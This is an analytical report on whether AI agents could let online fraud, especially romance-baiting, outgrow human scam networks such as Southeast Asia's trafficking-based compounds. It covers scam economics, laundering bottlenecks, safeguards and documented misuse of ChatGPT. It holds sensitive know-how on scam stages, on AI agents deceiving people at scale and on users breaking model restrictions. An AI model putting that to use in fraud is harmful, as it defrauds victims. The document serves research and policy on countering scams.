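# AI-automated fraud compared with human criminal networks, and the limits of software safeguards

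## How online fraud makes money and what limits its size

Online fraud means taking people's money by deceiving them over the internet or the telephone. Much of it works by social engineering, which means tricking someone into handing over money, access or information, without breaking into a system. Americans reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses in 2024, more than twice the figure for 2021, according to C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that studies criminal networks. Online scams made up a substantial part of the 2024 losses.

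Some scams take much more work than others. Sending a mass email to one more address takes almost none. Spear phishing takes some research, because the scammer uses facts about one particular person to write them a deceptive message. Romance-baiting, also called pig butchering, takes far more work, because the scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. It is an authorised payment scam, meaning that the victim makes the payment themselves, so it looks legitimate to the bank.

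### The four stages of a scam

A scam of this kind has four stages: contact, trust-building, extraction (the victim pays) and cash-out (the money becomes usable by the criminal). *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) describes these stages in romance-baiting, drawing on interviews with 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers. Contact begins with a "wrong number" text or a dating profile. The operator has to learn the target's job, city, family and investment experience within the first few conversations, and the team then decides whether to continue. Trust-building takes weeks or months of daily messages. Senior staff take over for extraction and bring the victim on to a fraudulent investment platform that displays invented gains and often allows a small real withdrawal to appear legitimate. Launderers then move the money through chains of transactions.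 If they use banks, they usually need a money mule, a person whose bank account receives and passes on stolen money, with or without that person's knowledge.

Gressel and colleagues treat cash-out as part of extraction. It helps to separate them, because a payment that a bank can still reverse is worth nothing to the criminal, and because the people who launder money are rarely the people who talk to victims.

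Most of the staff in scam compounds talk to targets. These compounds are guarded sites where many workers, often trafficked, run online scams under company-like management. Gressel and colleagues counted more than 500 suspected compounds in four countries and mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. In that division, 87 percent of the staff contacted targets and built trust with them, while the other 13 percent extracted the money, laundered it, managed the operation or did technical work. The exact share may differ elsewhere, but all the insiders described the same split, with junior workers talking and senior specialists taking the money.

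### The claim that AI agents remove the limit

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, checks the result and revises the plan, keeping its memory between rounds. In late 2026 an agent can keep up an invented persona through days of text messages, recall what its correspondent wrote earlier, and restart the conversation after a silence. Gressel and colleagues ran a small week-long test with models now more than a year old, in which 46 percent of volunteers installed a harmless app when the agent asked them to, compared with 18 percent when a human partner asked.

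The argument that such agents could carry fraud past the size of any human network goes like this:

1. Conversation is the main labour cost of a scam.
2. An agent can hold those conversations, and can hold many at once.
3. The number of conversations therefore stops depending on the number of workers.
4. One organiser could then run what now takes a company.

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that plenty of people reply to scam emails, and that the bottleneck is the slow work of talking them into sending money. With a language model, one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of scams in parallel, in any language. They added that the models of that time often made things up with great confidence, a serious fault in most jobs that is useful for fraud.

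Swartz, Marwick and Larson (2025) make a milder claim in *Scam GPT*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society. They call generative AI a "force multiplier" for existing tactics, meaning that it lets people who previously lacked the skill run the same scams faster and in better prose. They also argue that scams exploit social conditions such as insecure work, and so need social remedies as well as technical ones.

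Skeptics have studied what criminals do with AI tools. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe two possible futures. In the more disruptive one, someone packages agents into a "crime gang in a box" that an individual can buy and leave running. In the other, which they call vibercrime, coding assistants give modest help and the business of cybercrime stays the same. They searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found little disruption so far. Many forms of cybercrime already ran on automation and ready-made scripts, and beginners got more from those scripts than from a chatbot.

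The findings of Hughes and colleagues are good evidence against a wave of AI-made hackers, but weaker evidence about fraud. Their study leaves out organised crime groups, including those that run scam compounds. They also see AI making a difference in some areas, such as approach emails, social media bots and some romance scams.

Steps 2 and 4 also have weaknesses. In interviews from late 2024 and 2025, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour still cost less than paid access to a model. A syndicate that pays its workers little or nothing saves less by automating than a lawful call centre would, at least until model prices fall far enough or police raids make the workers expensive to keep. If agents replaced everyone who does contact and trust-building in that 300-person division, about 40 people would still remain, rather than a lone organiser. Gressel and colleagues expect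 humans to keep doing extraction in particular, because it is short and requires improvisation, and a mistake there wastes weeks of work.

### Three meanings of scale

"Scale beyond human networks" can mean contacting more people, taking more money or needing fewer criminals. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

Reach is the least informative measure of whether AI has changed the business, because spammers could already write to almost everyone. Takings depend on all four stages and can stay flat while messages multiply. Headcount can fall with no change in takings, and that would still matter a great deal to the police, who at present can raid a building full of workers. Gressel and colleagues list avoiding such raids among the incentives to automate. A fall in headcount would matter to the workers too. Schneier and Raghavan wondered whether it would be better or worse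 if automation led gangs to stop enslaving people to run scams but also let them run far more scams.

### Why scammers screen out sceptics

The best-known account of the effort scammers spend on conversation predates language models by a decade. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, reported that 51 percent of the scam emails in one online catalogue named Nigeria as the source of the promised money, and another 34 percent named some other West African country. He asked why scammers kept mentioning Nigeria when the name was already a warning sign and they could surely have named a different country.

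Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, answered that sending the email costs almost nothing, but handling the replies takes a lot of work. Each person who answers needs a long correspondence, and most will see through the story before paying. A false positive is a case wrongly picked out, such as an honest payment that a fraud detector flags. The scammer's false positives are the people who take up hours of conversation and never pay. An absurd opening message drives them off before the scammer has spent any time on them, and the few people who still reply are the most promising.

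The reasoning fits in one line:

Profit = N[d·t·(G − C) − (1 − d)·f·C]

- N is the number of people the scam reaches.
- d is the density of victims, the share of those people who would pay if the scammer pursued them.
- t is the true positive rate, the share of would-be payers whom the scammer does pursue.
- f is the false positive rate, the share of everyone else whom the scammer pursues.
- G is the payment from one victim.
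- C is the cost of one conversation.

The first term is what victims bring in, less the cost of talking to them. The second is the money wasted on people who never pay. (Herley's own formula counts G net of the conversation's cost; this version takes G as the gross payment and subtracts C.)

A hypothetical scam reaches 100,000 people, of whom one in a thousand would pay (d = 0.001). The scammer pursues all of those (t = 1) and 5 percent of the rest (f = 0.05), and each victim pays $2,000. That makes 100 victims and 4,995 false positives, or 5,095 conversations for $200,000 of income. If each conversation costs $50 in wages, the conversations cost $254,750 and the scam loses about $55,000. If each costs $0.50, the same victims still pay $200,000, but the conversations cost only about $2,500 and the scam makes a profit of about $197,000.

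In another invented example, the same scammer uses an absurd opening message, which loses 40 percent of the would-be payers (t = 0.6) but cuts false positives to a tenth of their previous level (f = 0.005).

| Opening message | Profit at $50 a conversation | Profit at $0.50 a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible (t = 1, f = 0.05) | −$55,000 | $197,000 |
| Absurd (t = 0.6, f = 0.005) | $92,000 | $120,000 |

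An absurd message keeps a scam profitable when humans handle the replies, because it puts off sceptics who would take up paid time. Once conversation is cheap, the message loses the scammer money, since sceptics no longer cost much and it also drives away people who could have been defrauded. This is why Schneier and Raghavan expected subtler scams with a much larger pool of victims. It also means that people can no longer rely on absurdity as a warning sign.

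Cheaper conversations also make people with less money worth robbing. The plausible version of the invented scam needs about 51 conversations to find each victim. If each conversation costs $50, the scam must take about $2,550 from each victim to break even, but if each costs $0.50, it needs only about $25. Patrick McKenzie, who writes about payments and fraud, made a similar forecast in the podcast *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*. He said that in early 2026 a tailored attack was worth mounting against a well-paid technology worker, and he predicted that within six to twelve months it would be worth mounting against anyone able to buy a $500 gift card.

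Herley drew a more comforting conclusion from the model, that the rarity of victims protects people more than one would expect. Cheap conversation threatens this conclusion most. Scammers cannot see who will pay, so they can only rank people by how promising they look and stop somewhere down the list. When victims are rare, scammers have to stop early and miss most of the people who would have paid. In one of Herley's examples, a successful attack earns nine times what a failed one costs. When the share of people who would pay drops from one in ten to one in a hundred, the best strategy finds about 24 times fewer victims, rather than the ten times fewer that simple proportion would give.

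But the stopping point depends on (1 − d)/d multiplied by C/G, so a hundredfold fall in C roughly cancels a hundredfold fall in d. Scammers can then profitably target people they used to leave alone because finding them cost too much.

Cheaper attempts also reduce the losses from bad luck. Herley considers a scammer who finds one victim per thousand attempts on average. That scammer has a 36.8 percent chance of finding nobody in the first thousand attempts. The loss would then be $20,000 at $20 an attempt, or $500 at $0.50, and the scammer couldn't tell whether the plan was hopeless or just unlucky.

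A commentary on the blog Cognition and Culture, *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, points out that Herley counted which emails scammers send and had no data on which ones succeed. Beginners with no money may simply be copying the Nigerian story, and it may work badly. This objection weakens Herley's reading of the emails but doesn't affect his arithmetic. Interviews by Gressel and colleagues also show operators openly doing what his model predicts. They drop targets who have little money, reply rarely or keep voicing doubts, to save labour for the rest.

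### The tightest stage

The formula sets no limit on how far profit can grow with N, because it assumes that every victim who agrees to pay yields usable money. By this formula, if 100,000 contacts earn $197,000, ten million should earn nearly $20 million. The assumption fails once some later stage reaches capacity.

The number of cases a scam can complete in a month is limited by the stage with the least capacity. If agents persuade 1,000 victims a month to pay, but the scammer's mule accounts can take only 150 payments, then at $2,000 each the scam brings in $300,000 a month instead of $2 million. Doubling the number of agents would increase revenue only by letting the scammer choose the 150 largest payments from a larger pool.

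Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, found a similar bottleneck in a related crime, the theft of banking passwords. A thief with a stolen password can order a transfer, but a US rule called Regulation E limits the customer's loss to $50, and the bank will try to reverse the payment. The thief therefore needs a mule, someone who turns the reversible payment into an irreversible one. In their example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and sends on $8,100 by irreversible wire transfer. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes the $9,000 back from the mule and returns it to the victim, leaving the mule $8,100 out of pocket.

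So each theft tends to use up a mule. The journalist Brian Krebs, whom Florêncio and Herley cite, found that most mules handle a single transfer. But passwords were abundant. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 banking passwords in ten days; at that rate, it would have needed about a third of a million mules a year to use them all. A report by the technology company Cisco put the ratio of stolen credentials to mule capacity at up to 10,000 to 1. That figure is a vendor's upper estimate, but asking prices also suggest that stolen accounts were hard to empty. Sellers offered accounts supposedly worth $5.3 billion for $163 million, or about three cents on the dollar. They would have had little reason to sell at that price if they could easily empty the accounts themselves.

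Florêncio and Herley confined their argument to transfers that US consumers had not approved, so it applies to authorised payment scams only by analogy. When victims send the money themselves, scammers have less reason to worry about reversal, but they still need an account in somebody's name, and banks freeze such accounts. Cryptocurrency loosens the limit further. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that criminals laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency through scam-linked accounts in four years, which suggests that the industry is not short of ways to cash out.

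Recruiting mules is itself social engineering, usually through a fake job, and McKenzie describes scammers offering work from home to people they have already robbed. An agent could hold that conversation too. The 150 in the example could therefore rise, though more slowly than the 1,000, because every extra mule has to be a real person with a bank account, and the account soon becomes unusable.

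Extraction could be a tighter bottleneck than cash-out if only a few senior people can do it well. Hughes and colleagues argue that for many criminal businesses the main barrier to growth is the difficulty of automating administration, customer management and cashing out while the police and infrastructure companies try to make all three harder.

### Software safeguards and institutional responses

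Software safeguards are technical protections. Some are built into the AI model or run by its provider, including trained refusals, content filters, account monitoring and bans. For example, *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently disrupted a Cambodian network that was using ChatGPT for romance, investment, gambling and fake-police scams. Other safeguards look for scams on phones, platforms and payment systems. Institutional responses are rules or organised actions that change who pays, who must act or who faces punishment. They include liability laws, duties on banks and platforms, sanctions and prosecutions.

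Refusals and bans mostly raise C. In the invented example, doubling the cost of a conversation from $0.50 to $1 would cut the profit by only about $2,500. To make the scam unprofitable again, safeguards would have to raise the cost above $39, which in practice means forcing the scammer to go back to hiring people. Schneier and Raghavan doubted that safeguards could do this. Users broke the restrictions on each new model within minutes of its release, and a scammer can also use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run without being monitored by its maker.

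Safeguards have since worked better than expected. Hughes and colleagues found evidence that providers' restrictions hold back new forms of harm, and that criminals on the forums mostly use mainstream products. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them reported using ChatGPT. As long as criminals prefer mainstream products, providers can monitor and close their accounts.

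Software on the payment side lowers the 150 instead, by helping banks spot mule accounts sooner. Each payment a bank stops costs the scammer $2,000 in the example, while a blocked conversation costs fifty cents. Whether a bank makes the effort depends partly on who bears the loss. McKenzie argues that intervening in the movement of money has worked better than asking users to be watchful, and gives the example of credit cards, where the law put fraud losses on the stronger party and left it to work out the details. Regulation E did much the same for bank transfers. It left the loss with the banks, which then had to find their own ways to catch and reverse bad payments, and password thieves came to need mules as a result.

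## The scam compounds of Southeast Asia

The scam compounds of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos are the largest human fraud operations and the benchmark that an AI workforce would have to exceed.

*Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), a report by a United States Institute of Peace study group, traces the compounds to the casino business. China bans gambling, so Chinese operators built casinos and online gambling firms in neighbouring countries. The online firms employed large marketing teams who befriended people in China over social media and persuaded them to open gambling accounts. When China closed its borders during the pandemic, gambling income collapsed, and the operators turned to romance-baiting, which needs much the same skills. From late 2020 they converted empty casinos in Cambodia into guarded compounds. Myanmar's elected government had been trying to close the gambling enclaves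 there, but the military coup of February 2021 ended that effort. By mid-2023 there were more than 30 scam enclaves along Myanmar's border with Thailand and nearly 100 along its border with China.

### How a compound works as a business

The owner of a compound often supplies the land, buildings and protection, while other companies run the scams inside it. At Shwe Kokko, on the Thai border, a developer called Yatai obtained land, armed security and the right to govern the site from a company belonging to the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia under Myanmar's army. Yatai then signed a $260 million contract with a Chinese state-owned builder for the first phase. Yatai planned to house as many as 100,000 people working in illegal online gambling.

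In Cambodia, members of the local elite own many of the compounds. In Laos, the syndicates mostly use special economic zones, where the state relaxes its usual rules to attract investors. The think tank New Lines Institute (2026) argues that this deregulation also suited organised crime. Armed gangs usually control the workers inside a compound, while militias or police guard the perimeter.

Much of what outsiders know about life inside the compounds comes from survivors. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) interviewed 19 of them for *A Wicked Problem* (2026) and reviewed the testimony of others. Some described compounds of more than 500 acres, with supermarkets, restaurants, brothels and casinos. Several scam operations can share a compound, and survivors said that operators sold workers from one to another within it. They also said that managers restricted contact between departments and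 access to other floors.

Recruiters advertise ordinary jobs in programming, sales, translation or restaurants. Candidates may go through several interviews, a typing test and a video test of their spoken English. But 37 percent of the 19 survivors knew and trusted the recruiter, and another 37 percent first heard of the job from someone they trusted. Scam companies also pay their workers to bring in others. Survivors mentioned bonuses of $300 to $2,000, and one man's managers told him he could leave only if he found two replacements. On arrival, most recruits lose their passports. Some come knowing that the work is fraud, but few of them expect the violence or realise they won't be able to leave.

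The typing and language tests suggest that companies want recruits who need little training, but they don't always get them. One expert told OHCHR about many survivors who did not even know how to use a phone, and someone has to teach such recruits the job from scratch.

Managers set targets for the money each worker or team had to bring in. One Bangladeshi man had to sign an 18-month contract committing him to make $200,000 in profit. A Thai survivor described targets of $9,500 a day. Survivors worked more than 16 hours a day, and sometimes through the night to reach people in other time zones. Managers tortured low-performing teams in front of the morning assembly. A Sri Lankan survivor said that people who missed monthly targets spent hours immersed in water tanks.

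Most of the survivors received some wages, but none received the full salary recruiters had promised. Fines for missed quotas turned into debts. Operators then charged people to leave. One survivor had to pay more than $3,000, and some families reportedly faced ransom demands of up to $100,000. The companies can therefore make money even from a worker who is bad at fraud, by ransoming or selling them, but they can't do this with an AI agent that performs badly.

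### Services that groups sell to one another

Scam companies can outsource some of their work, including money laundering. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Exploitation of Scam Centers in Southeast Asia* (2025) describes scammers hiring launderers through encrypted messaging apps. The launderers move the money across thousands of digital wallets before bringing it into the formal economy. One Telegram group belonged to a company tied to the militia that ran Kokang, a region of Myanmar on the Chinese border. Rival forces defeated the militia in January 2024, but the United States Institute of Peace found that the Telegram group still had more than 100,000 members afterwards and more than 200,000 posts a week about money laundering.

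Other marketplaces also sell the technical tools for scams. Shenawy (2025) reports in *UN: Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia Hits Record High* that an online market called Huione Guarantee offered both fraud tools and laundering, and handled more than $24 billion in transactions. Fake websites seem to be among the cheaper tools. Chinese state media reported that the authorities had taken down more than 3.8 million fraudulent sites by July 2022, yet the industry kept growing.

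The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) made this trade in services a main theme of its July 2026 threat assessment. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) quotes UNODC's regional representative, Delphine Schantz, as saying that the groups' operating model "looks like corporate franchising". In the longer statement in RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026), Schantz described specialised departments for laundering money, trafficking people, smuggling migrants and harvesting data, all connected to one network.

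The comparison to franchising is loose, because a franchisor sells a brand and a method to people who run their own branches, while the groups Schantz describes act more like suppliers to one another. *Crime Justice Trends* (2026), from the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, also describes syndicates as service providers that sell fraud tools.

Such a market would help a newcomer with AI agents. Someone who automated contact and trust-building could buy the website and the laundering from suppliers, who would have no reason to care whether a person or a program had talked to the victim. Suppliers could also do the work of some of the 40 or so people who would remain in the division that Gressel and colleagues mapped. The lone organiser is therefore more plausible than the headcount alone suggests, but would have to pay the suppliers and compete with the compounds for their services.

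### How many people work in the compounds

OHCHR puts the workforce at 300,000 people or more, from 66 countries. For the headcount, it cites the United States Institute of Peace, which had estimated two years earlier that at least 300,000 people worked in scams in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. The institute had taken most of its total from OHCHR's own August 2023 figures of 120,000 for Myanmar and 100,000 for Cambodia. SecurityWeek reported at the time that those figures came from unnamed "credible sources", and that OHCHR said only that this many people "may be held" and forced to run scams.

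The study group added 85,000 for Laos. It started from official figures for the Golden Triangle Special Economic Zone, the centre of the industry there. Of the zone's 120,000 residents, 74,000 came from China or Myanmar, and the group judged that most of these probably worked in scams or casinos. It then allowed for workers of other nationalities and for scam sites elsewhere in Laos. The estimate may include casino staff who took no part in fraud.

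In August 2023 Chinese state television estimated that at least 100,000 scammers were working in eastern and northern Myanmar. This is a partial check on the total, and it is close to OHCHR's figure for the whole country. China's government had reasons to stress the size of the problem, but its police were also questioning many people who had come back from the compounds.

Many later publications, including those of UNICRI and New Lines Institute, repeat the 300,000 figure, which makes it look better supported than it is. They don't agree on whether it is a minimum or a maximum. OHCHR writes "at least 300,000", while The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026), reporting on work by the UN's migration agency, gives "as many as 300,000" for the same three countries. The figure is best read as a rough estimate for 2023, because police and armies have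 since emptied some compounds and recruiters have refilled others.

The count of countries comes from a different source, a map by the police organisation INTERPOL of the home countries of trafficking victims between January 2023 and March 2025 (UN News, 2026). By July 2026 UNODC had raised the count to at least 80 countries and territories. The count can only rise as investigators identify more victims, and it includes a country whether one victim or ten thousand came from there.

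### How much victims lose

UNODC estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025. The South China Morning Post's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026) reports that most of this was investment fraud. Press accounts of the assessment give the range but not the method. Any such estimate has to include an amount for victims who never report, and that amount can easily exceed the reported losses.

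The same newspaper reports that losses at least tripled from 2023. UNODC (2024) had put the losses for that year at $18 billion to $37 billion. The top of the range rose threefold and the bottom nearly fivefold, but the lowest figure for 2025 is only 2.4 times the highest for 2023. The newer estimate also covers Australia and New Zealand, which the older one left out. Losses almost certainly rose a great deal, but these estimates don't establish that they at least tripled.

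### What one worker brings in

Dividing UNODC's loss figure by the 300,000 workers would be misleading. The figure covers victims in only one part of the world, and it includes money stolen by scammers outside the compounds. It leaves out the compounds' victims elsewhere, such as Americans, who lost more than $10 billion to Southeast Asian schemes in 2024, according to New Lines Institute.

The United States Institute of Peace gives revenue and workforce for the same operations:

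| Place | Workers in 2023 | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 120,000 | $15.3 billion |
| Cambodia | 100,000 | $12.8 billion |
| Laos | 85,000 | $10.9 billion |
| These three countries | 305,000 | $39.0 billion |
| Whole world | 500,000 | $63.9 billion |

Revenue per worker is about $128,000 a year in every row because the study group calculated revenue by multiplying the number of workers by an assumed $350 a day and by 365 days, so the agreement between rows is not evidence for the figure. The group took this method from an earlier UNODC estimate for Cambodia. The worldwide headcount is also largely assumed. Chinese sources estimated that more than a million people worked in Southeast Asia's online gambling industry before the pandemic, and the group assumed that at least half of them had moved into scams.

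The text of the same study gives $43.8 billion for the three countries, about $5 billion more than its table. OHCHR repeats the higher number. That number equals 300,000 workers at $400 a day, so it may be left over from an earlier version of the calculation.

The Bangladeshi worker's contract set a profit target of $200,000 in 18 months, or about $365 a day, which is close to the assumed average of $350. But this was a single contract, its target was set by managers who punished people for falling short, and average takings could be well below it. The Thai survivor's $9,500 a day is 27 times the assumed average and can hardly have been typical.

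New Lines Institute gives higher figures of $50 billion to $75 billion a year from at least 300,000 workers in Myanmar, Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines. That is $167,000 to $250,000 per worker, or less if there are more than 300,000 workers. A fair working figure is about $130,000 per worker a year, though it could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

A worker who brings in $350 a day on a 16-hour shift makes about $22 an hour for the compound. In romance-baiting, one victim a month who pays $10,500 would bring in the same amount. An AI agent would therefore not need to be very persuasive to match a compound worker, provided that it cost little to run and somebody could collect the money.

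The figure also helps explain why companies kept using captives. Even the largest recruitment bonus that survivors mentioned, $2,000, is less than a worker is assumed to take in six days. Companies also have to pay for beds, food, guards and rent, but they recover some of this from the workers through fines and inflated prices. OHCHR cites a case in which a single painkiller cost $50.

### What limits the human model

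Six things limit an operation of this kind: recruitment, coercion, language, physical exposure, protection payments and laundering capacity. AI agents would affect some of these much more than others.

Recruitment is the easiest part of the operation to remove. A compound that wants to double its conversations has to find and transport about twice as many people, and replace those who escape, die or buy their way out. An operator using AI agents would rent more computing power instead. Recruiters, brokers and transit routes would lose most of their business, although the operator would still need a few skilled people for extraction and technical work.

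An operation staffed by software would also not need coercion. Guards and locked buildings cost money, and the abuse makes enemies that fraud alone might not make. In October 2023, dozens of Chinese nationals died in an incident at a compound in Kokang. According to the United States Institute of Peace, this finally led China to stand back while armed groups under its influence attacked the militia that controlled the site. Captives also become witnesses. Both OHCHR and Gressel and colleagues learned how compounds work from people who had been inside them, and a software operation would leave very few such people to interview.

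Language limits whom a compound can defraud. Companies have made trafficked workers target their own compatriots because they share a language. Koroleva reports job advertisements aimed at speakers of nine European languages, including Polish, Dutch and Norwegian. A company that wants to target people in Norway must first find Norwegian speakers, who are scarce. Current language models write all nine languages well, which largely removes this limit for text. AI agents can also reach victims in other time zones without a night shift.

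AI agents would reduce a scam operation's physical exposure but not eliminate it. Satellites can photograph a site that holds thousands of people, neighbouring countries can cut off its electricity, and soldiers can surround it. Some human operators already reduce this risk by working from single apartments or hotels, and experts told OHCHR that certain operations can pack up and move within 24 hours. Agents would make small sites like these far more productive, but the operator would depend on a model provider or have to rent or own the hardware to run an open-weight model.

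Scam compounds pay for protection partly because they are large. Survivors saw police officers enter compounds and take money from managers, and operators who had been warned of raids moved or hid their workers beforehand. OHCHR cites UNODC's view that large scam centres "could not exist without some official complicity". An automated operation that fits in one room can run without the complicity of a whole district. Its organisers would still want to be in a country that won't arrest or extradite them, and their need for that protection does not obviously depend on the number of workers. The officials and militias who now make money from the compounds would also have a strong interest in finding out who had replaced their tenants.

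AI agents would change laundering capacity less than the other limits on fraud. The money typically passes through mule accounts, becomes cryptocurrency, moves between wallets, and returns to the banks through brokers who trade outside the cryptocurrency exchanges. Software has made some of these steps easier. The United States Institute of Peace describes launderers who use face-swapping programs and stolen identities to pass identity checks at the exchanges, which gives them nearly unlimited accounts there. But the brokers still need cash and their own bank accounts, and they would have to serve both the compounds and any new automated operations.

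Replacing the workers could even make cash-out a little harder. Syndicates force some captives to open bank accounts or hand over the details of existing ones, then use the accounts for fraud. One Thai woman faced criminal charges over her account after she was rescued. An operation without captives would have to find account holders elsewhere.

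## Scam networks caught using commercial AI

The compounds already use commercial AI, mostly as a tool for the workers they hold. *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), an Associated Press investigation with the documentary series *Frontline*, found that Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a compound in Myanmar, carried out romance scams using software built on American AI models. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and had four days to make each target fall in love. On a typical shift, he chatted with more than 100 people at once through dozens of profiles. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month.

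Targeting 50,000 people in a month means contacting about 1,670 a day, or one every 35 seconds of a 16-hour shift, so most of them can have received little more than an opening message. If he kept 100 four-day courtships going all month, he could finish about 750, or 1.5 percent of the people he targeted. Even that would have been hard without translation software, because his targets included a pastry chef in Turkey, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina.

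### Software sold to scam companies

The news agency worked with C4ADS to find out what such software does. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) analyses KT Smart Translation and the 007TG suite, two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines used.

KT translates messages inside the worker's apps on any of 14 platforms, so the worker can write in one language and the target can read in another. It uses four translation services, including Google Translate and ChatGPT, which together cover more than 100 languages. It also records the chats and can translate them into Chinese, so a Chinese-speaking supervisor can check what a worker has told a target in Turkish. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 stores facts the worker gives it about a profession and suggests replies in character, which lets someone with little schooling pose as a specialist.

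007TG was a suite of 13 products, and Di Girolamo concentrated on two. SCRM Champion gathers a worker's chats from 15 platforms on one screen, writes automated replies and suggests follow-up messages. It handles targets much as sales software handles customers. A worker can check whether a colleague has already written to someone, and the program can transfer targets between workers. It also tracks mood changes in targets' replies, which Di Girolamo thinks could help managers judge whether a worker is succeeding.

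The other product, CloudSeven, monitors the workers by recording their hours, taking random screenshots of their computers and using AI to write reports on their behaviour for managers. Only a business with a large staff has any use for it, so its makers evidently expected their customers to keep employing people.

Nobody outside KT seems to know who owns it. Its advertising names a Singaporean company that doesn't appear in Singapore's company register. Di Girolamo concluded from shared website registrations that 007TG was probably the same business as HiSeven, a Singaporean marketing firm. Both makers advertised to Chinese companies expanding abroad, and Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services, listed SCRM Champion and CloudSeven on its online marketplace. Many honest exporters would want a translator and a customer database, but Di Girolamo infers that the makers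 were courting criminals. The inference is based on their heavy advertising on Telegram, their cryptocurrency payments and the functions that hid a user's identity.

007TG shut down in December 2025, blaming hackers. Around the same time, trading ended on the public channels of Tudou Guarantee, a Telegram marketplace with strong ties to the scam industry, though C4ADS could not confirm a link between the two businesses.

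A program's code shows which AI models it can call, but not how scammers used them. C4ADS could not read SCRM Champion's encrypted code or tell which models, if any, CloudSeven used to monitor screens. Some of what Di Girolamo reports about SCRM Champion comes from a 2024 job advertisement for an engineer to build it, so the finished software may differ from that description. But other investigators have found the same kinds of tool. Witts (2026) reported in *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* that a TD Bank researcher showed translation software, reply generators and victim databases from the compounds at a security conference in August 2026.

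There is less evidence about the money. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1589* (2026) lists payments connecting 007TG to at least four scam networks, which together received at least $75 million. Nobody knows how much of that came from using the software. At roughly $130,000 per worker per year, fewer than 600 compound workers would bring in $75 million in a year, so the known customers were a small part of the industry.

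These tools ease two of the limits on a human workforce. Di Girolamo points out that operators can now recruit people regardless of what languages they speak, and the role-playing chatbot reduces the training those recruits need. Operators still need recruits, guards and a building. Translation may even make trafficking easier, because operators can put almost any captive to work.

Scammers can also work without special software. A Kenyan man held at KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, said many workers there used the free version of ChatGPT to write to Americans, according to Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025).

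### Cases published by OpenAI

AI companies have published the most detailed accounts of scams that use their models, but they choose which cases to publish and have an interest in appearing watchful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases are the most notable and novel the company has found, not typical misuse. Such cases are good evidence of what scammers can do with AI, but not of how often they do it.

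OpenAI's early cases mostly involved translation. *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that targeted men over 40, many of them in medical professions, by commenting on their posts about golf. The operators, who spoke mainly Chinese, used ChatGPT most often to translate their conversations with targets into and out of Japanese or English. They sometimes asked it to reply in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. Many attempts failed. Some comments got no response, and some targets told the scammer to leave them alone. Other conversations mentioned payments of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone had sent the money.

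By October 2025 OpenAI had disrupted further networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of them added AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it, according to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025). One Cambodian network used ChatGPT to fake an investment club. People who joined its WhatsApp group saw half a dozen members discussing their trades, but the scammers had written every part and translated the conversation from Chinese in a single block. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT for office work, including scheduling staff, keeping financial accounts and assigning desks and dormitory places.

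In July 2026 OpenAI published the Cambodian case that Schneier had mentioned. Its report, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), places the network in or near Poipet, a city with many reported compounds. The network's members ran several kinds of scam at once, and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to forge passports and legal notices. They also used it to advertise "chatter" jobs in Poipet, with flights, meals and visas included, and to keep records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned escape attempts.

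Those job advertisements are good evidence about automation because they show that a network with ready access to a capable language model was still paying to recruit people to chat. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets and took thousands of dollars from some of them, though OpenAI could not verify the losses.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers two more networks, both very likely in Cambodia. One, which OpenAI named False Witness, targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers posed as lawyers from at least six fictitious firms and offered to recover the losses for a fee. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages and make them sound like a lawyer wrote them, but they also produced forged bar association cards. The evidence is better than usual because the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm issued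 public warnings about the scam. However, the amounts, thousands of dollars per victim, come from the scammers' own messages.

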